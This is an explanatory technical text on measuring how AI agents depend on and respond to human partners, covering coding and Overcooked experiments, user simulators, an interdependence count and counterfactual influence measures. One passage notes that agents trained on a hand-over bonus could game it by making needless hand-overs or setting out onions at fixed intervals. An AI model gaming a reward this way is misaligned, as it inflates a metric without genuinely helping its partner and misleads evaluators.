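Another way to reveal dependence is to design tasks for which the person and the AI each lack something the task requires. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) did this for programming by hiding basic algorithmic problems in vague requirements, diagrams, poorly documented old code or business rules, which models struggled to interpret. They also added repetitive code and algorithms that most programmers never learn, which made the tasks slow for a person without AI. Each of their 45 templates could generate many tasks. They accepted a template only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of 20 tasks generated from it and other leading models each solved at most 10% of ten.

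The participants were 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and had up to an hour for each task.

| Condition | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| AI alone, with a researcher fixing procedural failures | 2.89% |
| Person alone | 18.89% |
| Person with AI | 31.11% |

The second condition is a useful addition to a solo baseline. The researcher gave no help with the logic of the task, so the low score shows that the AI needed more than someone to restart it when it got stuck.

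The team beat both solo baselines, but "neither succeeds alone" overstates the result. People working alone passed 36.7% of the easiest tasks, and the formal criterion requires only that people do better with AI than without it. The AI's score is near zero partly because Luo and colleagues selected tasks that models failed. The team's 30-point lead over the AI is weak evidence that the AI made good use of the person, because the person could often have passed without it. The team's 12-point lead over people alone is better evidence of dependence, but of people's dependence on the AI rather than the reverse.

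Luo and colleagues tested models that Copilot supported in July 2025 and expect later models to solve some of the tasks without help. Anyone reusing the tasks should therefore repeat the solo run with the model they are testing.

### A test with a simulated analyst

*Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, November 2026) used solo baselines, a random control and memory that could be switched off in a single experiment. The "analyst" was a program, and no human took part. The experiment tested whether the measures work, not whether collaboration helps people.

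The task was to find which sensors in a semiconductor factory best distinguish failed production runs from successful ones. An agent proposed charts of the sensor data, and the simulated analyst accepted, rejected or modified them. Li and Nakahara scored the charts against eight sensors they had picked beforehand by statistical analysis. They controlled how many of the eight the analyst knew, how readily it accepted proposals and how much it explored on its own.

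Over 4,980 sessions, the team beat both solo baselines in 34.7% of the settings. It did so in 93% of settings where the analyst knew none of the eight sensors, in 80% where it knew a quarter and in none where it knew half or more. This pattern partly follows from the design, because an analyst that knows all eight sensors already knows what raises the score. A control team that made random proposals never beat both baselines, so activity alone was not enough. But when Li and Nakahara changed the weights in the score, the team beat both baselines in 67% of settings, so the 34.7% is not a general estimate of how often collaboration helps.

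They also counted how many corrections the agent needed before its charts reached a set quality. When the agent retained the analyst's judgments from earlier sessions, the number fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. When they discarded the judgments, it rose from 1.95 to 2.47. Each session used data from a different period, so without the second condition, easier data in the later sessions could have explained the improvement.

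This comparison directly tests whether an agent uses its partner, because the two conditions differ only in whether the agent keeps what the analyst told it. It would also work with human analysts, though their judgments may be less consistent than a program's.

### Choosing the partner

Partner programs that follow simple rules need by far the fewest resources to run. Li and Nakahara ran all their sessions in 177 seconds on one processor core. Such partners are also repeatable and their behaviour is known in advance, but each covers only the behaviour that someone thought to write down.

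A model trained on human play covers more, but it can still give the wrong answer. Biswas and colleagues tested four zero-shot cooperation agents, known by the names of their training methods, with several kinds of partner. These are the average scores in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional:

| Agent | Scripted partner | Copy of itself | Learned human model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
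| COLE | 36 | 120 | 100 | 76 |
| MEP | 43 | 100 | 140 | 50 |
| HSP | 0 | 120 | 160 | 41 |
| FCP | 0 | 60 | 100 | 23 |

Scores also depend on how long a game lasts, so comparing the agents' ranks within a column is safer than comparing scores across columns. HSP ranked first with the learned human model but third with people, while COLE tied for last with the model and ranked first with people. An evaluator who relied on the model would have chosen the wrong agent, although the ranking in the last column is uncertain because the final study had only 31 people.

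The zeros in the first column are puzzling. The scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter, and Biswas and colleagues conclude that HSP and FCP failed to coordinate with it. But one cook can make soup alone in this kitchen, so ignoring the onions shouldn't by itself reduce the score to zero. The scripted partner may have got in the agents' way, or the agents may be poor at cooking without help. A run with an idle partner would help settle this, but none of the study's four partner types is idle.

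In conversational tasks, language models usually play the human, and they tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information up front and complained less. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people.

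A simulated customer who volunteers every detail is a serious problem for a test of dependence. The agent never has to ask, so an agent that would have asked looks the same as one that wouldn't. Better models don't reliably fix this. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, some of the simulator's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

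The choice of simulator also changes the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also matched some people better than others. Across levels of difficulty, success rates with simulated and real customers differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

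A simulated partner should also be able to take the same kinds of actions as a person. Users in *Collaborative Gym* (2024) could both message the agent and work on the task themselves, and 21–32% of their actions were direct work. A simulator that can only chat would miss these contributions.

Real people are the most time-consuming partners to test with. Seshadri and colleagues gave each participant 35 to 40 minutes to complete four tasks. People also adapt to an agent's habits, which can hide its inflexibility. But a claim about how an agent works with people needs evidence from people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the agents' ranking holds. The tests with people should include every serious candidate, because testing only the agent that ranked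 highest with the simulator would have missed COLE.

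## Count the actions by which each partner enables the other

Once an evaluator has recorded games with suitable partners, they can measure more than the score. Each recording lists every action both cooks took, so a program can count how often one cook's action made an action by the other possible. Biswas and colleagues devised such a count and applied it to four zero-shot cooperation agents.

### Facts, preconditions and effects

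The count relies on STRIPS, a notation for automated planning that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS describes a situation as a list of facts, each true or false. Overcooked agents usually receive the state of the kitchen as a list of numbers, so the evaluator first writes a function that turns each state into facts such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready".

Every action a then needs three lists:

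- **pre(a):** the facts that must be true before a cook can take the action.
- **add(a):** the facts that the action makes true.
- **del(a):** the facts that the action makes false.

In Overcooked, the count includes actions a cook performs on an object, such as taking an onion from the dispenser, putting a dish on a counter or lifting soup out of a pot, but not walking.

A program then searches the game for pairs of actions. Suppose cook j acts at time t and cook i acts k steps later. The two actions are interdependent if

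add(aⱼᵗ) ⊆ pre(aᵢᵗ⁺ᵏ)

which means that the facts cook j made true are among the facts cook i needed. Cook j is the giver and cook i is the receiver. Taken literally, the condition is too strict. Putting down an onion also frees the giver's hands, and the receiver has no need of that. The pseudocode in the extended version of the paper only checks whether a precondition of one cook's action matches any effect of the other's earlier actions, which is a more sensible rule.

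An interdependent pair counts as constructive if it reaches the goal and does not loop. It reaches the goal if the object involved ends up in a delivered soup. It loops if the giver ever gets the object back in the same state, or if the receiver had already held it in that state.

The pseudocode has three labels for the remaining pairs, "looping", "irrelevant" and "non-constructive", but no pair can receive the last one because a pair that reaches the goal without looping is already constructive. The non-constructive counts that Biswas and colleagues report are presumably the sum of the looping and irrelevant pairs.

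### One onion from the counter to the soup

In Counter Circuit, suppose the giver works beside the onions and the receiver beside the pots. Slightly simplified, the lists for one onion look like this:

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver takes an onion from the dispenser | Giver's hands are empty | Giver holds the onion | Giver's hands are empty |
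| Giver puts it on the counter | Giver holds the onion; counter is empty | Onion is on the counter; giver's hands are empty | Giver holds the onion; counter is empty |
| Receiver picks it up | Onion is on the counter; receiver's hands are empty | Receiver holds the onion; counter is empty | Onion is on the counter; receiver's hands are empty |
| Receiver puts it in the pot | Receiver holds the onion; pot has room | Onion is in the pot; receiver's hands are empty | Receiver holds the onion |

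The program finds one match between the cooks, "onion is on the counter", which the giver made true and the receiver needed. The receiver later adds two more onions, waits for the soup and serves it. The onion has reached the goal without going back to the giver, so the hand-over adds 1 to the constructive count. If the giver had passed all three onions over the counter, the soup would add 3.

The same hand-over counts as non-constructive if time runs out while the soup is still cooking, even though the receiver accepted the onion just as readily. The count therefore reflects both how willing the partners are to cooperate and how quickly they finish soups.

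The result also depends on which facts the evaluator writes down. When the receiver picks up the onion, the counter becomes free for the giver's next one, so the giver depends on the receiver too. An early version of the paper describes this as mutual reliance. But the published definition ties each pair to an object that must end up in the goal, which excludes the empty counter because it doesn't become part of the soup.

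### Offers made and offers ignored

The program also counts offers, which Biswas and colleagues call trigger actions. An offer is any action whose effect the partner could use, such as putting an onion on the counter. The share of offers that the agent never takes up is the closest the study comes to measuring bypassing.

The definition doesn't require the person to intend the action as an offer. Someone who puts down an onion to free their hands for a dish has made an "offer", and so has someone who puts out a fourth onion when the pot is full. The definitions in the early version also count completing a pot of soup as enabling the partner to collect it. If the published figures follow that rule, they count a person who fills a pot and serves the soup alone as having made an offer that the agent ignored.

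### Four agents, two kitchens and four kinds of partner

The four agents differ mainly in the partners they trained with.

- **FCP (Fictitious Co-Play):** Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. The different agents provide a range of habits, and the saved versions provide a range of skill. A new agent then learned to play with all of them while they stayed fixed. The less skilled versions mattered a great deal. With a learned human model, teams made 10.6 deliveries per game when training included them and 4.7 when it didn't.
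- **MEP:** *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a reward for variety within the group of training partners, so that they don't all settle on similar behaviour.
- **HSP (Hidden-Utility Self-Play):** *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives some training partners private rewards for events such as picking up an onion or putting one in a pot. These partners have preferences that the game's score doesn't explain, as people often do.
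- **COLE:** Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, aimed at agents that cooperate with some partners in their training group but fail with others. Their method maps how well each strategy works with each of the others and keeps generating new strategies to fix the failures.

The results below apply to agents from 2021 to 2023, and newer training methods exist. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), for instance, trains agents with partners produced by a generative model, which can also learn from small amounts of human play.

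Biswas and colleagues tested each agent with the four kinds of partner compared earlier. They used the layouts Counter Circuit (optional cooperation) and Forced Coordination (required cooperation), but included the scripted partner only in Counter Circuit. The human partners were university students aged 18 to 31, and nearly two thirds had never played the game. Each student played a practice round with a script and then 16 rounds with trained agents, and answered six questions after every round.

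### Results with people

These are the averages for teams of one person and one agent:

| Agent | Optional: score | Optional: constructive count | Optional: offers unused | Required: score | Required: constructive count | Required: offers unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.89 | 70% | 57 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.92 | 82% | 44 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.38 | 81% | 61 | 12.05 | 41% |
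| FCP | 23 | 0.97 | 98% | 35 | 7.06 | 37% |

When cooperation was optional, the agents left 70 to 98% of people's offers unused. Even in the kitchen that required cooperation, where a team can't score if the agent ignores its partner, 37 to 41% of offers went unused, perhaps because they came too late or because the agent already had enough onions. The gap between the kitchens, from 32 points for COLE to 62 for FCP, is therefore better evidence of bypassing than the raw percentage. It is still imperfect evidence, because the kitchens also differ in layout, and an agent that can reach the onions itself loses little by ignoring some of the person's.

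Biswas and colleagues also found that the score and the constructive count correlated at 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation, but only at 0.19 in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. They conclude that the score is a reliable proxy for cooperation only when cooperation is required.

The first of these correlations is largely a matter of arithmetic. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving area, so three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. Each soup earns 20 points, so the count should be about a fifth of the score. COLE's average score of 56.87 implies a count of 11.37, which is exactly what the program found, and the counts for the other three agents are within 2% of the prediction. The match suggests that the program works, but because the count here is nearly proportional to the score,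 it adds no information about cooperation beyond the score.

In the optional kitchen, a soup can involve anything from no hand-overs to several, so the count adds information. But a team that finishes more soups also has more chances to make constructive hand-overs. COLE has the highest count in the table, but dividing by the number of soups gives about 0.5 hand-overs per soup for COLE, 0.4 for MEP, 0.7 for HSP and 0.9 for FCP, the agent with the worst score. An evaluator should report both the total and the rate.

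FCP's figures also show why the direction of a hand-over matters. FCP left 98% of people's offers unused, yet its teams averaged almost one constructive hand-over per game. Most of these must have come from people using what the agent had put down or cooked. The early version of the paper defines separate counts for what each party gives and receives, but the published results combine them. The relevant measure of whether an agent depends on people is how often it was the receiver.

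The participants had a better opinion of the agents than these counts suggest. After rounds in the optional kitchen, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner responded to their attempts to work with it, and 3.31 to the statement that it tried to work with them. Both averages are slightly above the neutral 3, and the differences are statistically significant, although the test treated 169 ratings as independent when many came from the same people. Biswas and colleagues take the mismatch between ratings and counts as a reason not to rely on ratings alone. But the participants may have noticed forms of help that the program doesn't count, such as an agent stepping aside.

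### Results with other partners

Teams with similar scores can work in different ways, and the clearest evidence comes from agents paired with their own copies. In the optional kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, or six soups, but COLE's teams averaged 10.23 constructive hand-overs and HSP's averaged 1.82.

With the learned human model, more hand-overs did not mean higher scores. COLE had the most hand-overs, 7.52, but scored only 100, while HSP scored 160 with 4.5. A team can have a high count and still work slowly, so the count doesn't measure how good the team is.

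All four agents did badly with the script that supplied onions. COLE left 89% of the offers unused and MEP 76%, while HSP and FCP used none. Biswas and colleagues compare the constructive counts with an upper bound, the count if both cooks had followed the passing strategy. COLE reached 0.60 out of 4.4. The bound should be the same for every agent, since it assumes two cooks following a fixed strategy, but the reported bound is 4.4 for COLE, 6.6 for MEP and 0 for HSP and FCP. It may be the number of hand-overs each team would have needed to make the same soups by passing. If so, it understates how much cooperation the weaker agents missed.

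### Errors in the paper and a conflict with earlier results

Several figures in the published paper don't agree with one another:

- It describes the user study as having 36 participants, but five of them took part in a pilot and the final sample was 31.
- MEP's constructive count with the script is 0.83 in the table and 1.83 in the text. Either is far below the stated bound of 6.59.
- The text claims that in self-play, non-constructive pairs outnumbered constructive ones in every optional case. COLE's row contradicts this, with 10.23 constructive pairs and 6.58 non-constructive ones, and FCP had none of either.
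- MEP has exactly the same constructive counts with its own copy as with the learned human model (1.05 in the optional kitchen and 29.5 in the required one), although the scores differ. One pair of numbers may be a copying error.
- The paper sets the task as three soups within a time limit, and the extended version describes rounds of 60 seconds to serve a single soup. But the best teams with people scored 120, which is six soups.

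The gap between the kitchens appears for every agent, so these problems don't affect the main pattern, but they do make small differences between agents hard to trust.

A more serious problem is that an earlier study, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found nearly the opposite for HSP. In that study, HSP scored about 148 in Counter Circuit with a script that put onions on the middle counter, while Biswas and colleagues report a score of 0 with a similar script. The earlier study also counted the onions that people and agents passed to each other. HSP passed onions more often than the other three agents tested, which included FCP and MEP, and was the only agent that could both supply and collect them.

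The two studies may have used different trained copies of HSP, different time limits or scripts that behaved differently when the agent got in the way. The earlier study was also a test of its researchers' own method. Running both sets of agents with both scripts would resolve the disagreement between the studies. Until then, the finding that HSP cannot use a passed onion applies only to the copy and script in the later study.

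### Adding the count to the reward

If agents ignore offers because the score never rewards accepting them, an obvious remedy is to reward hand-overs directly. Biswas and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with FCP, MEP and HSP. They changed the training reward to

r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming

where r_teaming measures constructive interdependence. Over 5 million time steps, the agents trained this way made more and more constructive hand-overs, while those trained on the task reward alone hardly changed. The task scores of the two groups were similar.

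The similar scores are encouraging but not conclusive. HSP's final agents trained for 100 million steps, so 5 million may be too few to show whether the extra reward lowers a well-trained agent's score. The experiment also reports training curves rather than tests with people.

The bonus could reward needless hand-overs. The rule against loops stops two cooks from earning it by passing one onion back and forth, and the goal rule stops them from earning it by filling the counters with onions that nobody cooks, but neither rule requires the hand-over to help. A cook standing next to the onions could wait for the partner to fetch one and still earn the bonus, as long as the onion ended up in a delivered soup.

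The incentive to pass onions unnecessarily depends on how much weight each hand-over gets. If a hand-over counts as 1 and a soup as 20, passing all three onions raises the value of a soup from 20 to 20.9. Two cooks would then score higher by passing even if it cut their output from 100 soups to 96. This loss is small, but a larger weight would justify a larger one. An evaluator can check for it by comparing the time per soup with and without the bonus, particularly in open kitchens, where working separately is faster.

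An agent that sets out onions at fixed intervals can also earn the full bonus. Once an agent has trained on the count, a high count is no longer independent evidence that it cooperates, so the evaluator needs another test, such as changing what the person does.

HSP instead gives private rewards only to the training partners, and the final agent learns from the game's score alone. If a partner dislikes putting onions in pots, the agent has a reason to do it, but it gains nothing from a pointless hand-over. The earlier study suggests this can produce agents that pass onions often, though later results with the same method leave that in doubt.

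### Help that the count misses

*Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) describes easy kitchens where two agents can work in separate areas and rarely need to interact, and harder ones where they have to get through narrow passages without colliding. In either kind, a pair could coordinate perfectly without handing anything over, and its count of enabling actions could be zero.

People notice when an agent keeps out of their way. Participants in Strouse and colleagues' study reported that some agents seemed to know to go around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved. The researchers treated a larger share of time spent moving as a rough sign of fewer collisions, and FCP moved the most in every kitchen except the one with forced cooperation. In the study that introduced HSP, participants in a ring-shaped kitchen found that only HSP made way for them.

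Adding the fact "this square is free" to the STRIPS description would count stepping aside as enabling the partner's next move. It would also count many coincidences, because every step a cook takes frees a square that the partner may happen to walk through later.

The count also doesn't capture how partners divide the work by area. Strouse and colleagues compared how evenly people and agents used two pots. People and FCP used both about equally, while the other agents strongly preferred one, which fits badly with a person who uses both. Biswas and colleagues deliberately exclude divided work. Teamwork researchers call this pooled interdependence, meaning that each member adds a separate part to the total. The count includes only sequential and reciprocal interdependence, in which one member's action makes another's possible.

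The program doesn't count harmful actions either. In a kitchen with both onion and tomato soup, HSP's developers counted how often agents wrongly added an ingredient to a pot that already contained tomatoes. HSP did this 0.21 times per game, and the other agents did it 0.37 to 0.41 times. STRIPS already lists the facts that each action makes false, so an evaluator could count how often one party's action makes false a fact that the other was about to need.

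The count also cannot show that the receiver needed the help, only that the work went through the partner. A cook who picks up an onion that a partner left on the counter might otherwise have taken one from the dispenser a few steps later.

Tasks without clean symbols are a bigger obstacle. The extended version by Biswas and colleagues applies the method to an imaginary search-and-rescue mission in which firefighters and nurses look for victims in a burning house. It represents information as a fact, so a firefighter who finds a victim enables a nurse to reach the victim. It also represents putting out a fire as a precondition for quick treatment, because a nurse needs 100 time steps to treat someone in a burning room and only 20 otherwise. The method can therefore count help that is useful but not essential, if the evaluator thinks of it in advance.

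The same example shows how easily the rules can exclude a useful action. A nurse hands a medical kit to a colleague to free their hands, then takes it back and uses it on a victim. The program excludes the hand-over as a loop because the kit returned to its owner in the same state. The proposed fix is to label the kit with the reason for the hand-over. An evaluator can fix such cases one by one in a mission with a few dozen facts. When a person and an agent write a report together, it is much harder to list what must be true before someone can improve a paragraph, or to decide whether a comment that changed the agent's plan "ended up" in the final text.

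### Contribution shares and idle time

Simpler measures are based on how much each party did. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* uses the self-cooking ratio, a player's share of the onions the team puts in pots, and the self-delivery ratio, a player's share of the team's deliveries. The study compared real people with learned human models on these ratios and found that the models covered only a narrow part of the range of human play. Other researchers measure idle time, the share of the game in which a party does nothing.

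The table applies these measures to four invented teams that each deliver six soups in an optional kitchen.

| What happens | Person's share of onions put in pots | Person's share of deliveries | Agent's idle time | Constructive count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cook makes three soups and disregards the other | 50% | 50% | Low | 0 |
| The agent uses whichever pot the person leaves free, and each makes three soups | 50% | 50% | Low | 0 |
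| The agent stands still and the person makes all six soups | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The agent keeps setting out onions, and the person cooks and serves them | 100% | 100% | Low | 18 |

Contribution shares show when one party does all the cooking, which the constructive count doesn't show. But they don't credit the agent for supplying onions, so they don't distinguish the last two teams. Idle time does, and the constructive count shows that the person used what the busy agent produced. None of the measures distinguishes the first two teams, although only the agent in the second team responds to the person.

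Idle time also needs careful interpretation. A cook may be right to stand idle while waiting for soup or letting someone pass, and an agent that keeps bumping into its partner can look busy. In Strouse and colleagues' study, human players spent little of the game moving.

Contribution shares depend heavily on speed. An agent can act many times while a person reaches for a key, so it will do most of the work whatever its policy towards its partner. When HSP's developers tested agents with people, they inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's actions, because participants in earlier trials had been uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could contribute little to the score. Evaluators who compare shares should match speeds in a similar way and exclude the added pauses from the agent's idle time.

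## Test whether the agent changes its behaviour when the human does

To tell whether an agent responds to the person, an evaluator has to compare what the agent did with what it would have done if the person had acted differently in the same situation. The size of the difference is the person's counterfactual influence on the agent. A count of hand-overs can't show this influence.

### A measure of influence

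Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed the best-known measure in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used it to reward agents during training, but it also works as a test.

Suppose the agent sees the person's action h before it chooses its own action a. Let z be everything else that could affect that choice, namely the agent's other observations and its memory of the game so far. The agent's policy gives each action a probability, p(a | h, z).

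The evaluator works out these probabilities for every action h₁, h₂, … that the person could have taken, and averages them:

p(a | z) = Σₖ p(hₖ | z) p(a | hₖ, z)

Each weight p(hₖ | z) is the probability that the person takes that action. The average describes how the agent would behave if it took no account of what the person did. The influence of the person's actual action h is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

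influence(h) = Σₐ p(a | h, z) log₂ [ p(a | h, z) / p(a | z) ]

The result, in bits, is zero if the person's action leaves the agent's probabilities at their average, and grows as the probabilities move away from that average.

A single action's influence describes one choice. To describe the whole situation, the evaluator averages over the person's actions. Since p(h | z) times p(a | h, z) is the joint probability p(h, a | z), the average is

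Σₕ p(h | z) influence(h) = Σₕ Σₐ p(h, a | z) log₂ [ p(h, a | z) / ( p(h | z) p(a | z) ) ]

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two actions, which is how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can pass an onion or fetch a dish, and the person is equally likely to wait at the pot or fetch onions.

| | Agent passes an onion | Agent fetches a dish | Influence |
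|---|---|---|---|
| Person waits at the pot | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.168 bits |
| Person goes for onions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.126 bits |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.147 bits |

The top row gives 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.3263 − 0.1585 = 0.1678. The second row gives 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) = −0.2427 + 0.3685 = 0.1258.

An agent that always passes an onion in one case and always fetches a dish in the other would average 1 bit, the highest possible score here. An agent that sets out onions at fixed intervals would score 0.

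The average depends on the person's habits as well as the agent's policy. If the person went for onions only 1% of the time, the average would fall from 0.147 to 0.007 bits, although the agent would respond as before. An evaluator who compares agents should use the same weights for each, for instance by treating every tested action as equally likely. It also helps to report the change in probability. Here, the agent is 40 percentage points more likely to pass an onion when the person waits at the pot.

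### Measure each direction separately

Mutual information is symmetric, so 0.147 bits is also how much the agent's action reveals about the person's. The procedure establishes the direction of influence by specifying who acted first and whose action the evaluator changed.

Testing whether the agent responds to the human matters whenever one party does all the adapting. The agent that always went round the kitchen counterclockwise strongly influenced its human partners, but they may not have influenced it at all. In that case, a single symmetric figure for influence would make the agent look responsive when only the people had adapted.

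Human-to-agent influence is easier to measure than agent-to-human influence, because the evaluator can rerun the agent from the same moment as often as they like. The evaluator saves the state of a game, including the agent's memory, changes what the person did and runs the agent again. If the agent receives only the state of the kitchen, the evaluator also has to change that state to match the person's new action. For example, if the person now puts an onion down instead of holding on to it, the rerun needs an onion on the counter. If the agent then picks up the onion, its behaviour depends on what the person did, even if it would have picked it up whoever had put it there.

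When an agent's action probabilities are not available, the evaluator has to estimate them by running the agent repeatedly. With too few runs, an unresponsive agent can look responsive. Suppose an agent ignores the person and picks one of two actions by coin toss. If the evaluator runs it once for each of two human actions, the agent's two choices will differ half the time, and the estimated influence will then be 1 bit. The estimate will average 0.5 bits, although the true value is 0. Running the agent several times with the human action unchanged shows how much its behaviour varies by itself. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) uses repeated runs in this way to measure how much one AI model's answers shift another's, with a separate score for each direction.

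**Agent-to-human influence** is harder to measure, because a person put through the same moment twice remembers the first time. One solution is a randomised trial. At suitable moments, a program randomly picks one of two sensible actions for the agent, and the evaluator compares what people do next. This gives an average effect over many moments and people, whereas Jaques and colleagues measure influence at a single moment.

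The number of trials needed depends on the size of the effect. If people collect an onion in 50% of trials after one agent action and 90% after the other, about 20 trials per action give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 390 trials per action. Trials with the same person resemble one another, so real studies need more.

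The other solution is to train a model to predict the person's next action and then change the agent's action in the model. The resulting estimate of influence is only as accurate as the model. Zero-shot cooperation agents have ranked in a different order when tested with learned human models than with real people, and the same kind of error would distort the estimate.

### Agents rewarded for influencing others

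Jaques and colleagues tested their measure on groups of five artificial agents, with no people involved. The agents earned points by collecting apples in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. Each agent tried to maximise its own reward, and some also earned a bonus for influencing others.

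The three experiments differed in how the influence worked:

- **Actions:** Influencers acted first, and the program calculated their influence directly from the other agents' policies. In one Cleanup game, the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, so agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether there were any.
- **Messages:** Agents sent each other symbols and earned the bonus when a symbol changed another agent's next action.
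- **Models of others:** Each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used its predictions to estimate its own influence, so it no longer needed access to their policies.

These are the groups' final total scores. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalises agents when their rewards differ too much from the group's.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
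| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with models of others | 392 | 588 |

All three kinds of influence bonus produced higher scores than training on the agents' own reward alone, but none beat inequity aversion in both games.

In the message experiment, an agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of time steps. If the same holds for people and agents, an evaluator who picks moments at random will mostly pick ones in which the agent had no reason to respond. It makes more sense to test the moments when the person makes an offer, asks for something or gets in the way.

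Jaques and colleagues also found that agents that were influenced more often by messages earned more reward themselves. Across 100 training set-ups, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They concluded that the messages contained useful information, which is plausible, but the correlation doesn't show that responding to messages raised the rewards. Some set-ups may have produced more capable agents that were better at both using messages and collecting apples.

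### Messages that inform but change nothing

A message can be informative without influencing anyone. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where another party's messages change the agent's behaviour. An agent that accurately announces "I'm fetching onions" shows positive signalling, but the announcement is no evidence that it would respond to a request.

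Lowe and colleagues had pairs of agents play simple games to show that signalling can occur without listening. Each agent saw both players' payoffs, exchanged messages with the other and then chose an action. The payoffs were new in every round. They measured signalling by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In one version, they replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so the messages could not have been useful.

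| Actions per player | Speaker consistency, normal messages | Speaker consistency, scrambled messages | Speaker consistency, separate networks | Normal games in which messages had almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 99.9% |

The agents signalled just as much when nobody could receive their messages. This was a by-product of their design, because one neural network produced both the action and the message. Its layers learned to sort situations by the action they called for, and the messages reflected this sorting. Speaker consistency largely disappeared when separate networks produced actions and messages.

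The agents also had little to gain from using each other's messages. Lowe and colleagues trained a network to predict a player's action and found that it did about as well without that player's message, because the payoffs already contained most of the information. A person's message could be redundant in the same way if it describes something the agent can already observe. A fair test of whether an agent uses messages therefore needs messages with useful information that the agent doesn't already have.

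Lowe and colleagues measure listening by the causal influence of communication, which they calculate as follows:

1. Generate a new game and record what each agent observes.
2. For every message the sender could send, find the probability that it sends it.
3. Find the probability of each of the receiver's actions after that message.
4. Multiply the two to get the joint probability of each message and action.
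5. Calculate the mutual information between message and action within that game.
6. Repeat for many games and average the results.

This is the same quantity as the average influence above, with a message in place of the person's action. The fifth step matters because pooling data from different situations can hide influence completely. Suppose an agent supplying onions switches to dishes when a person says "swap", and one supplying dishes switches to onions. If the person says nothing, the agent carries on. If each job is equally common and the person says "swap" half the time in each situation, the agent then supplies onions in half of the cases with "swap" and half of those without it. The mutual information between the message and the agent's next job is 0 bits in the pooled data, but 1 bit, the maximum, within each situation.

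Under the published algorithm, a message with no effect should score 0, but the lowest scores in the paper are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of messages available in the three sizes of game, so the calculation probably left out a normalising term. If so, subtracting each minimum from the corresponding average gives corrected scores of 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000, which supports the conclusion that the messages had almost no effect.

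Lowe and colleagues warn against removing messages altogether when testing an agent that has already trained with them. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input, even if the missing part contained no useful information. Tests with an idle partner have the same problem, because an agent that has trained only with active partners may do badly simply because an idle one is unfamiliar. Replacing one ordinary human action or message with another avoids much of this problem.

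Comparing agents trained with and without a message channel isn't conclusive either. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that the channel adds capacity to the network, which could help the agent learn even without any communication.

### Why recordings of play are not enough

Influence is hard to measure from recordings of ordinary games because the actions of two people or agents can be related without either influencing the other. Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, define X as a cause of Y if an outside intervention that changes X can change Y. If X and Y are statistically dependent, then X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both.

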